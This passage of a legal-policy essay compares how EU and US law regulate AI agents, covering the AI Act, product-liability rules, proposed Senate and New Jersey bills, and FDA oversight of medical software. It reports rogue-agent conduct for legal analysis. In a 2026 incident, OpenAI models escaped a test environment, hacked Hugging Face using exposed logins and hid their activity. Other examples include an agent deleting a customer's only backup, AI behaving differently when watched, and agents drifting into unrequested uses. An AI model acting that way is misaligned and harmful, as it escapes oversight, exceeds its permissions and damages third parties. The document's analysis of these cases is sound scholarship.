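Under the omnibus, the original provider must give a new provider technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. Authorities can fine it for refusing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The furniture maker therefore loses this help, because the software company's exclusion of recruitment both made the furniture maker the provider and freed the software company from cooperating. The furniture maker could try another amended rule, under which suppliers of models,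 tools and services must agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider of a high-risk system, but a supplier that has ruled out recruitment has little reason to sign. The furniture maker's safest course is not to use the agent for hiring, and lawmakers may have intended that.

An agent can also begin a high-risk use that nobody chose. Suppose the furniture maker asks it to reduce unpaid invoices, and the agent starts rating individual customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay later. The software company excluded credit scoring, and the furniture maker never requested it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. A user becomes a provider by changing the purpose, which the furniture maker arguably does if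 it discovers the scoring and lets it continue. Until then, it is hard to say that anyone has a provider's duties.

The draft guidelines rule out two ways of avoiding the high-risk label. A company cannot avoid it by splitting a decision among several agents, because agents whose outputs feed into one another's decisions count as one system. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that having a person approve the result does not avoid the label either, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

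Even a fixed purpose can be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation, in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. An agent that trains employees on the job, for example, may or may not count as vocational training.

### Why general-purpose models have a separate chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for a model without a stated use. A large language model can draft a poem, debug a program or rank job applicants, so its developer has no single purpose to assess. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this gap much more visible, and in December 2023 Parliament and the Council agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Under the original scheme, a small company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have had to answer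 for a model it had not trained and could not fully inspect. If the law had instead classified every general-purpose model as high-risk, the model's developer would have had to assess it for uses it might never hear about.

The chapter separates the model from the system built on it. An agent that runs on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, as Nannini and colleagues emphasise, and often two companies with different duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because those models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm across the Union.

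| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The intended use | The model's capabilities, presumed sufficient if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
| Main duty | Meet the requirements for that use | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Check before release | Conformity assessment and CE marking | The developer's own evaluation, without a CE mark |
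| Who enforces the rules | Usually national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign it must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The code calls for testing a model both with single questions and as part of a larger system with tools. By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

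Gardhouse and colleagues think this part of the Act deals best with unreliable agents, and call it comparatively comprehensive and adaptive. A developer might have to give an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and check whether it starts pursuing its goal in harmful ways. The safeguards work less well once such a problem exists. Blocking a request for weapon-making instructions is fairly simple, but it is harder to stop an agent that adopts a bad strategy gradually, through steps that each look harmless. The code also lets developers decide which of its many suggested safeguards are appropriate.

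These rules come closer to regulating an activity than the rest of the Act does. The developer must address risks from building the model as well as from selling and using it, and must keep reassessing them. Lawmakers thus moved away from the usual product method for a product without a stated use, although the duties still attach to a particular model.

The chapter does not fill the gap for every agent. The agent that deleted a customer's only backup was probably not doing anything on the list of high-risk uses, so its maker would not have to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight, logging or robustness. If the underlying model posed a systemic risk, its developer would have to consider loss of control, but one lost backup is far below the scale of harm the chapter is meant to prevent.

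### Retraining within and outside declared limits

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the definition also covers programs that never learn. A high-risk system that does learn needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

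Changes that a system makes by learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined and assessed them before sale, according to the recital that DATUREX reproduces. The provider must also describe them in the technical documents. American regulators of medical software accept planned changes in a similar way.

Suppose a company sells banks a credit-scoring system that it retrains every month on recent repayments. In its assessment, the company declares that each new version will use the same kinds of data, miss no more than 8% of the borrowers who later default, and keep the difference between men's and women's approval rates below 5 percentage points. It also checks through testing that versions within these limits meet the Act's requirements.

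- **In March**, the new version misses 7% of defaults and the gap in approval rates is 4 points. Both figures are within the limits, so the company can release it without a new assessment.
- **In April**, the new data come from months when many part-time workers lost their jobs, and the gap rises to 9 points. The company did not plan for this, and the gap raises doubts about whether the system still meets the requirements on bias. The change is probably a substantial modification. The company must reassess the April version before banks use it, or discard it and keep the March version.

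A change that breaks a declared limit requires a new assessment only if it also affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the April version had only taken a second longer than planned to produce a score, it would probably not need a new assessment.

The method depends heavily on how the company sets its limits. The company has an incentive to make them wide, and nobody outside it has to check them before sale, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves. But the company must be able to show the authorities that the system would comply anywhere within those limits. Limits on monthly change are also riskier than limits on total change. If the company promised only that the gap would grow by no more than one point a month, the gap could still grow by 12 points in a year.

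A bank that retrains the system on its own customers' data, in a way the company's plan doesn't cover, may be making a substantial modification and so become the provider. This seems fair if the bank has data scientists who chose to do it, but it is harsher on a bank that switched on a feature called "personalise" without understanding what it did.

All of this requires that someone can measure the change. An agent's behaviour may drift because of its instructions, data, tools or earlier actions, and nobody may be able to tell which of them caused the drift. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The maker of a learning agent could still comply by keeping versions fixed, recording what changes and testing the result.

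### Stored memory and new tools

The credit-scoring example involves new weights, but many agents change while their weights stay the same. Suppose an agent that helps a bank assess loan applications writes itself a note that customers from one district often pay late, then recommends refusing other applicants from that district. The note has much the same effect as retraining the model on biased data.

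Nannini and colleagues read "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering an agent's accumulated memory. This is the better view, because the Act regulates the whole system and memory is part of it. But it does not settle whether a particular note is a substantial modification, since the provider planned for the agent to keep notes but could not know their contents. A sensible provider would specify in its assessment what the agent may store, for how long, and how the provider tests the effect on the agent's decisions. A note about a customer's preferred language would then be a planned change, while a rule about a district would not.

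Whether or not the memory counts as a modification, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act concentrates on this danger and mostly leaves out others, such as changes in an agent's objectives.

New tools are easier to handle, because somebody usually connects them on a known date. If the bank lets the loan agent make payments as well as recommendations, an error can move money before anyone has seen it. The new connection could therefore undermine the system's compliance with the oversight and security requirements. If it did, and the provider had not covered payments in its assessment, the connection would be a substantial modification, and a bank that made it would become the provider. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that finds a new online service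 by itself or writes its own program to do a task. The provider could list the permitted tools and block all others, but this would remove some of the flexibility that customers pay for.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle many of these cases.

### Can a person oversee thousands of steps?

The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand and override its decisions, notice unexpected behaviour, and stop the system safely.

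Suppose a recruitment agent takes 5,000 steps, such as opening files, comparing CVs and writing messages, in an eight-hour day. A person approving every step would have less than six seconds for each. Nobody could do this properly, and there would be little point in using an agent if a person had to approve everything it did.

The Act requires oversight that is proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every step. The provider could let the agent sort CVs freely but require the overseer's approval before it rejects anyone. If the agent proposed 40 rejections a day, an overseer working eight hours would have 12 minutes for each. The provider could also limit which files the agent can open and use software to flag unusual behaviour.

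This works if the provider knows in advance which steps are dangerous, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that providers often will. Somebody has to specify what triggers an automatic shutdown, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist once the agent has sent an email or paid a bill. Harm can also build up through small decisions. In an experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. An overseer might have approved most of those sales.

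The system's automatic records and the provider's monitoring after the sale are better suited to catching gradual harm, because someone can examine a month of decisions together. A weekly check of the recruitment agent might show that it was rejecting older applicants unusually often. The omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The guidance will include a voluntary template, which replaces the binding one in the original Act. One weakness of monitoring is that AI systems may behave differently when they expect to be watched, as they did in research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues.

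They also argue that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but does not require deployers to implement them. That claim goes too far, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and the Act refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Their broader complaint is stronger. The deployer often decides what an agent can access and how much it may do on its own, yet the Act places far fewer requirements on deployers than on providers.

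### What standards and guidance can fix

Gardhouse and colleagues trace many of these problems to the product approach, which they call "artifact-centric". It assumes that a company can identify a system's risks before sale and that those risks stay fairly stable. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change after sale. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, similarly want oversight to move towards the "orchestration layer", where agents interact with one another.

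Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about working within the Act. They think it already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and that providers mainly need to know how to comply. They advise a provider to start by listing the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider of a customer-service agent that only answers questions has fairly light duties, but an agent that helps decide who gets credit is high-risk, even if both agents use the same software. They expect the technical standards to help. For example, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is.

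Standards could settle many practical questions, such as what an agent should log, which actions need approval and how to test its memory. They may help less with accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single answer is correct. The draft standard suggests ways to measure accuracy but sets no minimum level. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. So far, the law itself mentions agents only in passing. The omnibus added "Agentic AI", without defining it, to a list of technologies that outside assessors use to describe their expertise, and most uses on the high-risk list don't need an outside assessor.

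Some of the difficulty has little to do with the legal category, since regulators would also need technical experts if they licensed AI companies. The omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which will include many agents from the largest AI companies. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 and pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute.

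A product law can also judge products by their reasonably foreseeable uses instead of relying on intended purpose, as the EU's general law on consumer products does. Lawmakers could have applied that test to agents, and they still could without giving up the product approach.

The product approach more clearly caused the flaw in how the Act divides duties between makers and users. A maker can test an agent with the tools it knows about, but it cannot assess every combination of permissions and company data that customers will choose. Standards cannot correct this, because they only explain how to meet duties that the law already imposes. A standard can call for the software company to warn the furniture maker against giving its agent access to every bank account and customer file, but only legislation could require the furniture maker to assess the danger before switching the agent on.

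## Product liability: Europe's directive and the US bills that declare AI a product

The AI Act can keep a dangerous system off the market, but it does not compensate people the system has harmed. Europe handles compensation largely through the revised product liability directive, which lawmakers adopted in October 2024 to replace one from 1985. American lawmakers have proposed several bills with a similar aim, but none has become law. Some declare AI a product because American courts have never settled whether software is one.

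### What the European directive changes

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it also covered software that a customer downloaded or used online. The new directive covers software however the customer gets it, including AI systems that run on the maker's own servers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

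The directive also excludes information as such, in line with a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because the program is a product but its answer looks like information. The maker should probably be liable, since the software's function is to answer questions, whereas a newspaper only carries its columns.

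Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. In 2017 the European Parliament worried that learning robots would leave nobody responsible.

Suppose a family buys a heating agent in January 2027. It later learns to save money by switching off the boiler on cold nights, and in December 2028 the pipes freeze and burst. Under the 1985 directive, the maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update while the product is under the maker's control. Control includes being able to send updates, which most makers of AI systems can do, so they remain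 responsible for changes after the sale, although claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market.

The family's case would also be easier to prove. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The family would not have to explain how the agent's weights led it to switch off the boiler. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

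Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for professional purposes. It therefore gives no claim to a job applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening tool, or to a business that loses its only backup because an AI agent deleted it.

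The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country missed the deadline, claimants there would be worse off, because an individual generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a company. But judges would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

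### The fault-based directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day in September 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law, including those with claims against a deployer or for harms such as discrimination, but it would not have made anyone strictly liable.

Suppose an employer ignored its duty of human oversight and its hiring tool unlawfully rejected an applicant. If the applicant proved the employer's fault and showed that the fault had probably influenced the tool's output, the judge would have presumed that it caused the output. Judges could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

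In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, protested that this would leave liability for AI uncertain. Opponents of the proposal thought that the AI Act and the product liability directive were enough. That view is hard to accept in the case of the rejected applicant, because the product liability directive does not help them.

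The two proposals probably fared differently because one updated an existing law. Member states had applied product liability rules for decades, while the AI Liability Directive would have required them to adjust their general fault-based liability rules for a single technology.

### Product, service or speech

American product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of that law defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. It also counts other things as products if the context is similar enough, but it excludes services. Software on a disk could pass as tangible, but a chatbot that people use through a website looks more like a service.

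Software can also look like speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. In 2020 another appeals court considered an algorithm that New Jersey judges used in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A mother had sued the algorithm's creators after prosecutors charged a released man with murdering her son. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because strict liability for recommendations could conflict with free speech.

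Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies raised these doubts about a chatbot app. Her fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with the company's characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Garcia's product liability claims proceed. Conway ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned design defects rather than expressive content, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. One defect Garcia alleged was that the app did not check users' ages.

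The line between design and content is less clear than the ruling suggests, because a missing age check could harm the boy only through what the characters then told him. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

Her ruling decided only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue, and it does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

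### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could remove the doubt by statute. Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the US Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025). In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked why AI should be different.

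The findings in the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* describe AI systems as products that "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". This is an odd reason to call something a product, since ordinary products don't make decisions. In 2017 the European Parliament cited much the same observation as a reason to look beyond the existing categories. Another finding in the Act mentions teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them.

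The definition of an AI system is very broad. It covers software that uses algorithmic methods to make or support predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions for a given objective, whether or not the software learns. A lender's fixed scoring formula would probably qualify. A claimant could sue the developer on any of four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design.
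- It failed to take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition when sold. Here the developer is strictly liable, even if it took "all possible care".

A claimant who alleges careless design must normally also prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk. The bill does not impose this requirement on strict liability claims or define a "defective condition". Many claimants would therefore prefer to plead strict liability, and judges would have to decide what counts as a defect.

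| | European directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Individuals | Individuals, alone or as a class, and federal and state attorneys general |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, and damage to property or data outside professional use | Death, injury and property damage, plus financial loss, harm to reputation and emotional distress |
| When the defect must exist | Before the product leaves the maker's control | At the time of sale or distribution |
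| Help with proof | Disclosure of evidence and several presumptions | Judges may infer a defect from the kind of accident; breaking a safety law counts as a defect |
| Contract terms that limit liability | Invalid against the injured person | Unenforceable if they waive rights or limit liability unreasonably |

The rule on contracts responds to a practice that the Future of Life Institute (2026) criticizes, in which developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the underlying model.

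The bill is less clear about learning than the European directive. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, and it relieves the developer of responsibility for a change only if a deployer made it deliberately. The developer therefore remains responsible if a system learns harmful behavior on its own. But the defect must exist at the time of sale. The family with the burst pipes would have to argue that the heating agent was already defective in January 2027 because it could learn to switch off the boiler.

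Deployers have few duties under the bill. They are liable as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, and they are liable in the developer's place if it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise they can ask the court to dismiss them if the developer is a party to the case and can pay, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A furniture maker that carelessly gave an agent access to every bank account would not be liable as a developer, because it neither substantially modified the agent nor intentionally misused it. The victim might still sue it for negligence under state law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

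Headings in the bill refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who can sue does not include companies.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would give AI developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a step towards product liability. Legislators in Illinois and New York have also proposed product liability for AI, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

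### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbots consumer products under state law, which the appeals court interpreted narrowly in 2020. Three Assembly members introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. A committee approved it 5–1–1 two weeks later, and in mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.

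The bill would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care over design and distribution. Read literally, the duty goes beyond product liability, because a user would have to prove an injury but not a defect. A judge might still require proof of a defect, since the bill places the duty within a product framework.

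The duty would also apply to businesses that offer a chatbot they did not develop. An airline that put another company's chatbot on its website could therefore be liable for injuries to users. The bill also contains rules that have little to do with defects. Providers could not sell chat logs, would generally have to delete them within two years, and could not present a chatbot's output as professional advice. Each violation of these rules could cost $5,000.

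The text of New Jersey's A5607 comes from the "People-First Chatbot" model bill by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The groups treat chatbots as products, not people. This resembles the state laws that deny AI personhood, but A5607 also identifies who must pay.

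A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts. A5607 has no such exception for injuries. However, it protects users, and an AI agent can harm people who have never used it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI's most powerful models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. They used exposed logins to enter at least four other services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). About 1,200 agents had broken out of a test environment and tried to hide their activity, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Hawley's hearing on 30 September also covered attacks on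 the Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government.

Hawley, who called agents "a product," wanted makers to be responsible if they built the product "in a reckless kind of way" and it then caused serious harm, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room, according to Roll Call.

A person who broke into Hugging Face could go to prison. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. The engineers who started OpenAI's test may not have intended a break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge the agents. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly warned that current law might make nobody liable when an agent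 does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Weil's warning is more convincing for criminal law than for civil claims. Ohm thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could already support cases against AI companies. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he still asked Congress for two changes. One would let people sue developers and deployers under the main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, when an agent commits a cyberattack. The other would make developers and deployers strictly liable for death or serious physical injury linked to such an attack.

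Ohm's strict liability rule would cover a patient who died because an agent had shut down a hospital's computers, but not the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was physically injured in it.

### Two bills written for agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) wrote that day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, but LaCasse described it the next day as a plan.

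Although Hawley calls agents products, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes conduct. As 葉 describes it, operators and developers could face criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

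This standard for developers is lower than the "reckless design" that Hawley had announced before the hearing. The largest AI companies test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a question of negligence. Negligence is a common basis for civil claims but an unusual one for criminal punishment, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to jail.

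It would matter whether the developer or the operator was at fault if a customer had removed the developer's safeguards or given the agent stolen passwords, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was both developer and operator.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a draft of her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October (Targeted News Service). The bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc), and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help Hugging Face, which had no contract with the agents' developer for the task and suffered no physical injury.

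Trahan's title refers to misconduct rather than defects. Her draft is therefore closer to the rule that makes employers answer for their employees.

### Objections from industry and the free-speech argument

AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, as Giella notes. They also point out that customers and users influence what a system does. In November 2025, OpenAI made a version of this argument in response to a lawsuit over a California teenager's suicide, claiming that he had misused ChatGPT. The AI LEAD Act would limit this defense, because its strict liability covers products that people misuse in reasonably foreseeable ways. A developer can easily foresee that a teenager in distress will confide in a chatbot, but not that a company will secretly retrain an agent to commit fraud, and in that case the bill would make the company that retrained it liable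 as a developer.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, want developers to be liable for the safety of their products but prefer existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who must pay for a rogue agent's damage or how careful developers must be. Courts could eventually answer these questions, but a case can settle before they do, as Garcia's did.

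The usual economic objection is that liability slows innovation. At Hawley's hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, stressed the need to keep up with China. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill's sponsors reply that it prescribes no particular steps for developers. That answer is fair for a large company that can insure itself and raise its prices, but less persuasive for a volunteer who publishes a model for free. Unlike the European directive, the AI LEAD Act does not exempt such volunteers. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law if the claimant sued afterwards, so developers could not have priced in that risk.

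Another US Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would instead protect some developers from liability for errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI product to serve a client. The professional would bear more of the risk.

Free speech is a more fundamental objection because no statute can override the First Amendment. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output deserved the same protection as songs and video games, whose makers had defeated earlier lawsuits over suicides. Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, leaving the question open, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

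The AI LEAD Act includes a finding that it imposes product liability "without implicating expressive speech", but that finding cannot settle whether the bill violates the First Amendment. The bill counts a highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior" as harm, and a chatbot would usually cause such distortion through what it tells people. A court is more likely to uphold duties that do not depend on the content of a conversation, such as checking users' ages.

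The argument is much weaker for agents that act. An agent that opens someone else's server with a stolen password does so through a text command, but using the password is not protected expression.

### A working agent that causes harm

Even if the law declares an agent a product, the injured person must still show that the agent was defective. In the earlier example, an agent reduced a company's computing bill by deleting an idle server that held a customer's only backup. If the backup contained one person's family photographs, the European directive would apply.

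A European court would ask how much safety people are entitled to expect. Most people would expect software to check before destroying the only copy of someone's photographs, so the customer has a good case even though the agent reduced the bill as instructed. Under the AI LEAD Act, the customer could propose an alternative design in which the agent keeps the contents of a deleted server for 30 days. This safeguard would cost little, and the developer would struggle to explain why it was missing.

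Defect is harder to prove for an agent that breaks into a website to complete its task. An agent that never used a password it found would be safer, but customers often want an agent to find and use passwords that belong to them. The developer can train the agent to tell those passwords from others, but the training will sometimes fail. The claimant would then have to show that different training would have worked better, which few people outside the largest AI companies can test. The Future of Life Institute calls proof of negligence or defect an "impossible burden" when only the developer has access to the evidence. That exaggerates the difficulty in the case of the photographs but is close to the truth here, at least without European rules on disclosure.

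Requiring proof of a defect can leave victims without compensation when an agent is as safe as anyone can make it. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a server once in 100,000 jobs, human administrators do so once in 20,000, and nobody knows of a better design. The owner of photographs on a deleted server has lost just as much as if the agent were defective, but could not prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and might struggle to show that people are entitled to expect a safer agent.

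American makers are liable for a toaster that leaves the factory with a loose wire, however careful they were, because it departs from their design. The owner would struggle to apply this rule to the agent's error, since every copy of the agent follows the same design. The AI LEAD Act makes this harder still by counting unexpected behaviour as part of the design. That provision seems to hold developers responsible for surprises, but it could leave claimants having to prove an alternative design. They could avoid this requirement only if judges interpreted "defective condition" broadly in strict liability claims.

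Trahan's approach would make the developer pay for harm its agent causes, whether or not the developer could have made the agent safer. That may seem unfair to the developer of an agent five times as reliable as a human, but it would make the agent's price reflect the harm it causes. If one job in 100,000 ended in a wrongful deletion that cost the victim $50,000, compensation would add 50 cents to the cost of each job.

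## Medicine: a device to be cleared or a practitioner to be licensed

To protect patients, American law relies mainly on the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate medical devices and on state boards to license doctors. Medical AI could come under either system, because a company sells it and it does part of a doctor's work. Since the 1980s the FDA has treated medical software as a device, but it has mostly not regulated software whose advice a doctor can check. Now that companies want AI to prescribe drugs without a doctor, some lawmakers have proposed treating it as a practitioner.

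### Software that a doctor can check

In 1976 Congress defined a medical device broadly enough to include almost any article intended for diagnosing or treating disease, but the definition did not mention software. The FDA issued a draft policy on computer products in September 1987 and revised it in 1989. The revised draft exempted software that allowed "competent human intervention" before it affected a patient, according to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996). A program that suggested diagnoses to a doctor could qualify, but software that controlled an X-ray machine could not, because a wrong dose would reach the patient before anyone could correct it.

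The FDA relied on a licensed doctor to catch the program's mistakes. That is reasonable if the doctor can recognise a mistake, but a doctor who can overrule a program may not know why it is wrong. The FDA withdrew the policy in 2005 because it no longer suited the medical software that had developed.

Congress dealt with this weakness in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

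1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

A program that recommends a blood-pressure drug could escape FDA regulation if it shows the guideline and test results behind the choice, but a neural network that gives only the drug's name could not. The fourth condition, that a doctor be able to review the basis for the recommendation, is difficult for language models to meet because they can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how they reached the answer.

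The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance added requirements not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

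The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, and they found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The drawback of the change is that people tend to accept a computer's suggestion, and a doctor who sees only one option has less reason to think about others. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for a suggestion, and software for patients can still be a device.

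Device law can also cover software that works without a doctor's judgement. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Product testing suited IDx-DR because it did one narrow task and experts could check its answers.

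European law also treats medical AI mainly as a product, under the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Palmieri (2024) adds in *The Renewed EU Legal Framework for Medical AI* that data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Where that right applies, a doctor needs real power to question the result, rather than merely watching the software decide.

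### How a cleared device can change

Makers of medical devices normally need a new FDA review before they make a significant change. For AI that its maker retrains every few months, this could mean a constant series of applications. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA review future changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts:

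- **The changes.** The maker lists what it intends to alter, such as retraining the model on images from newer scanners.
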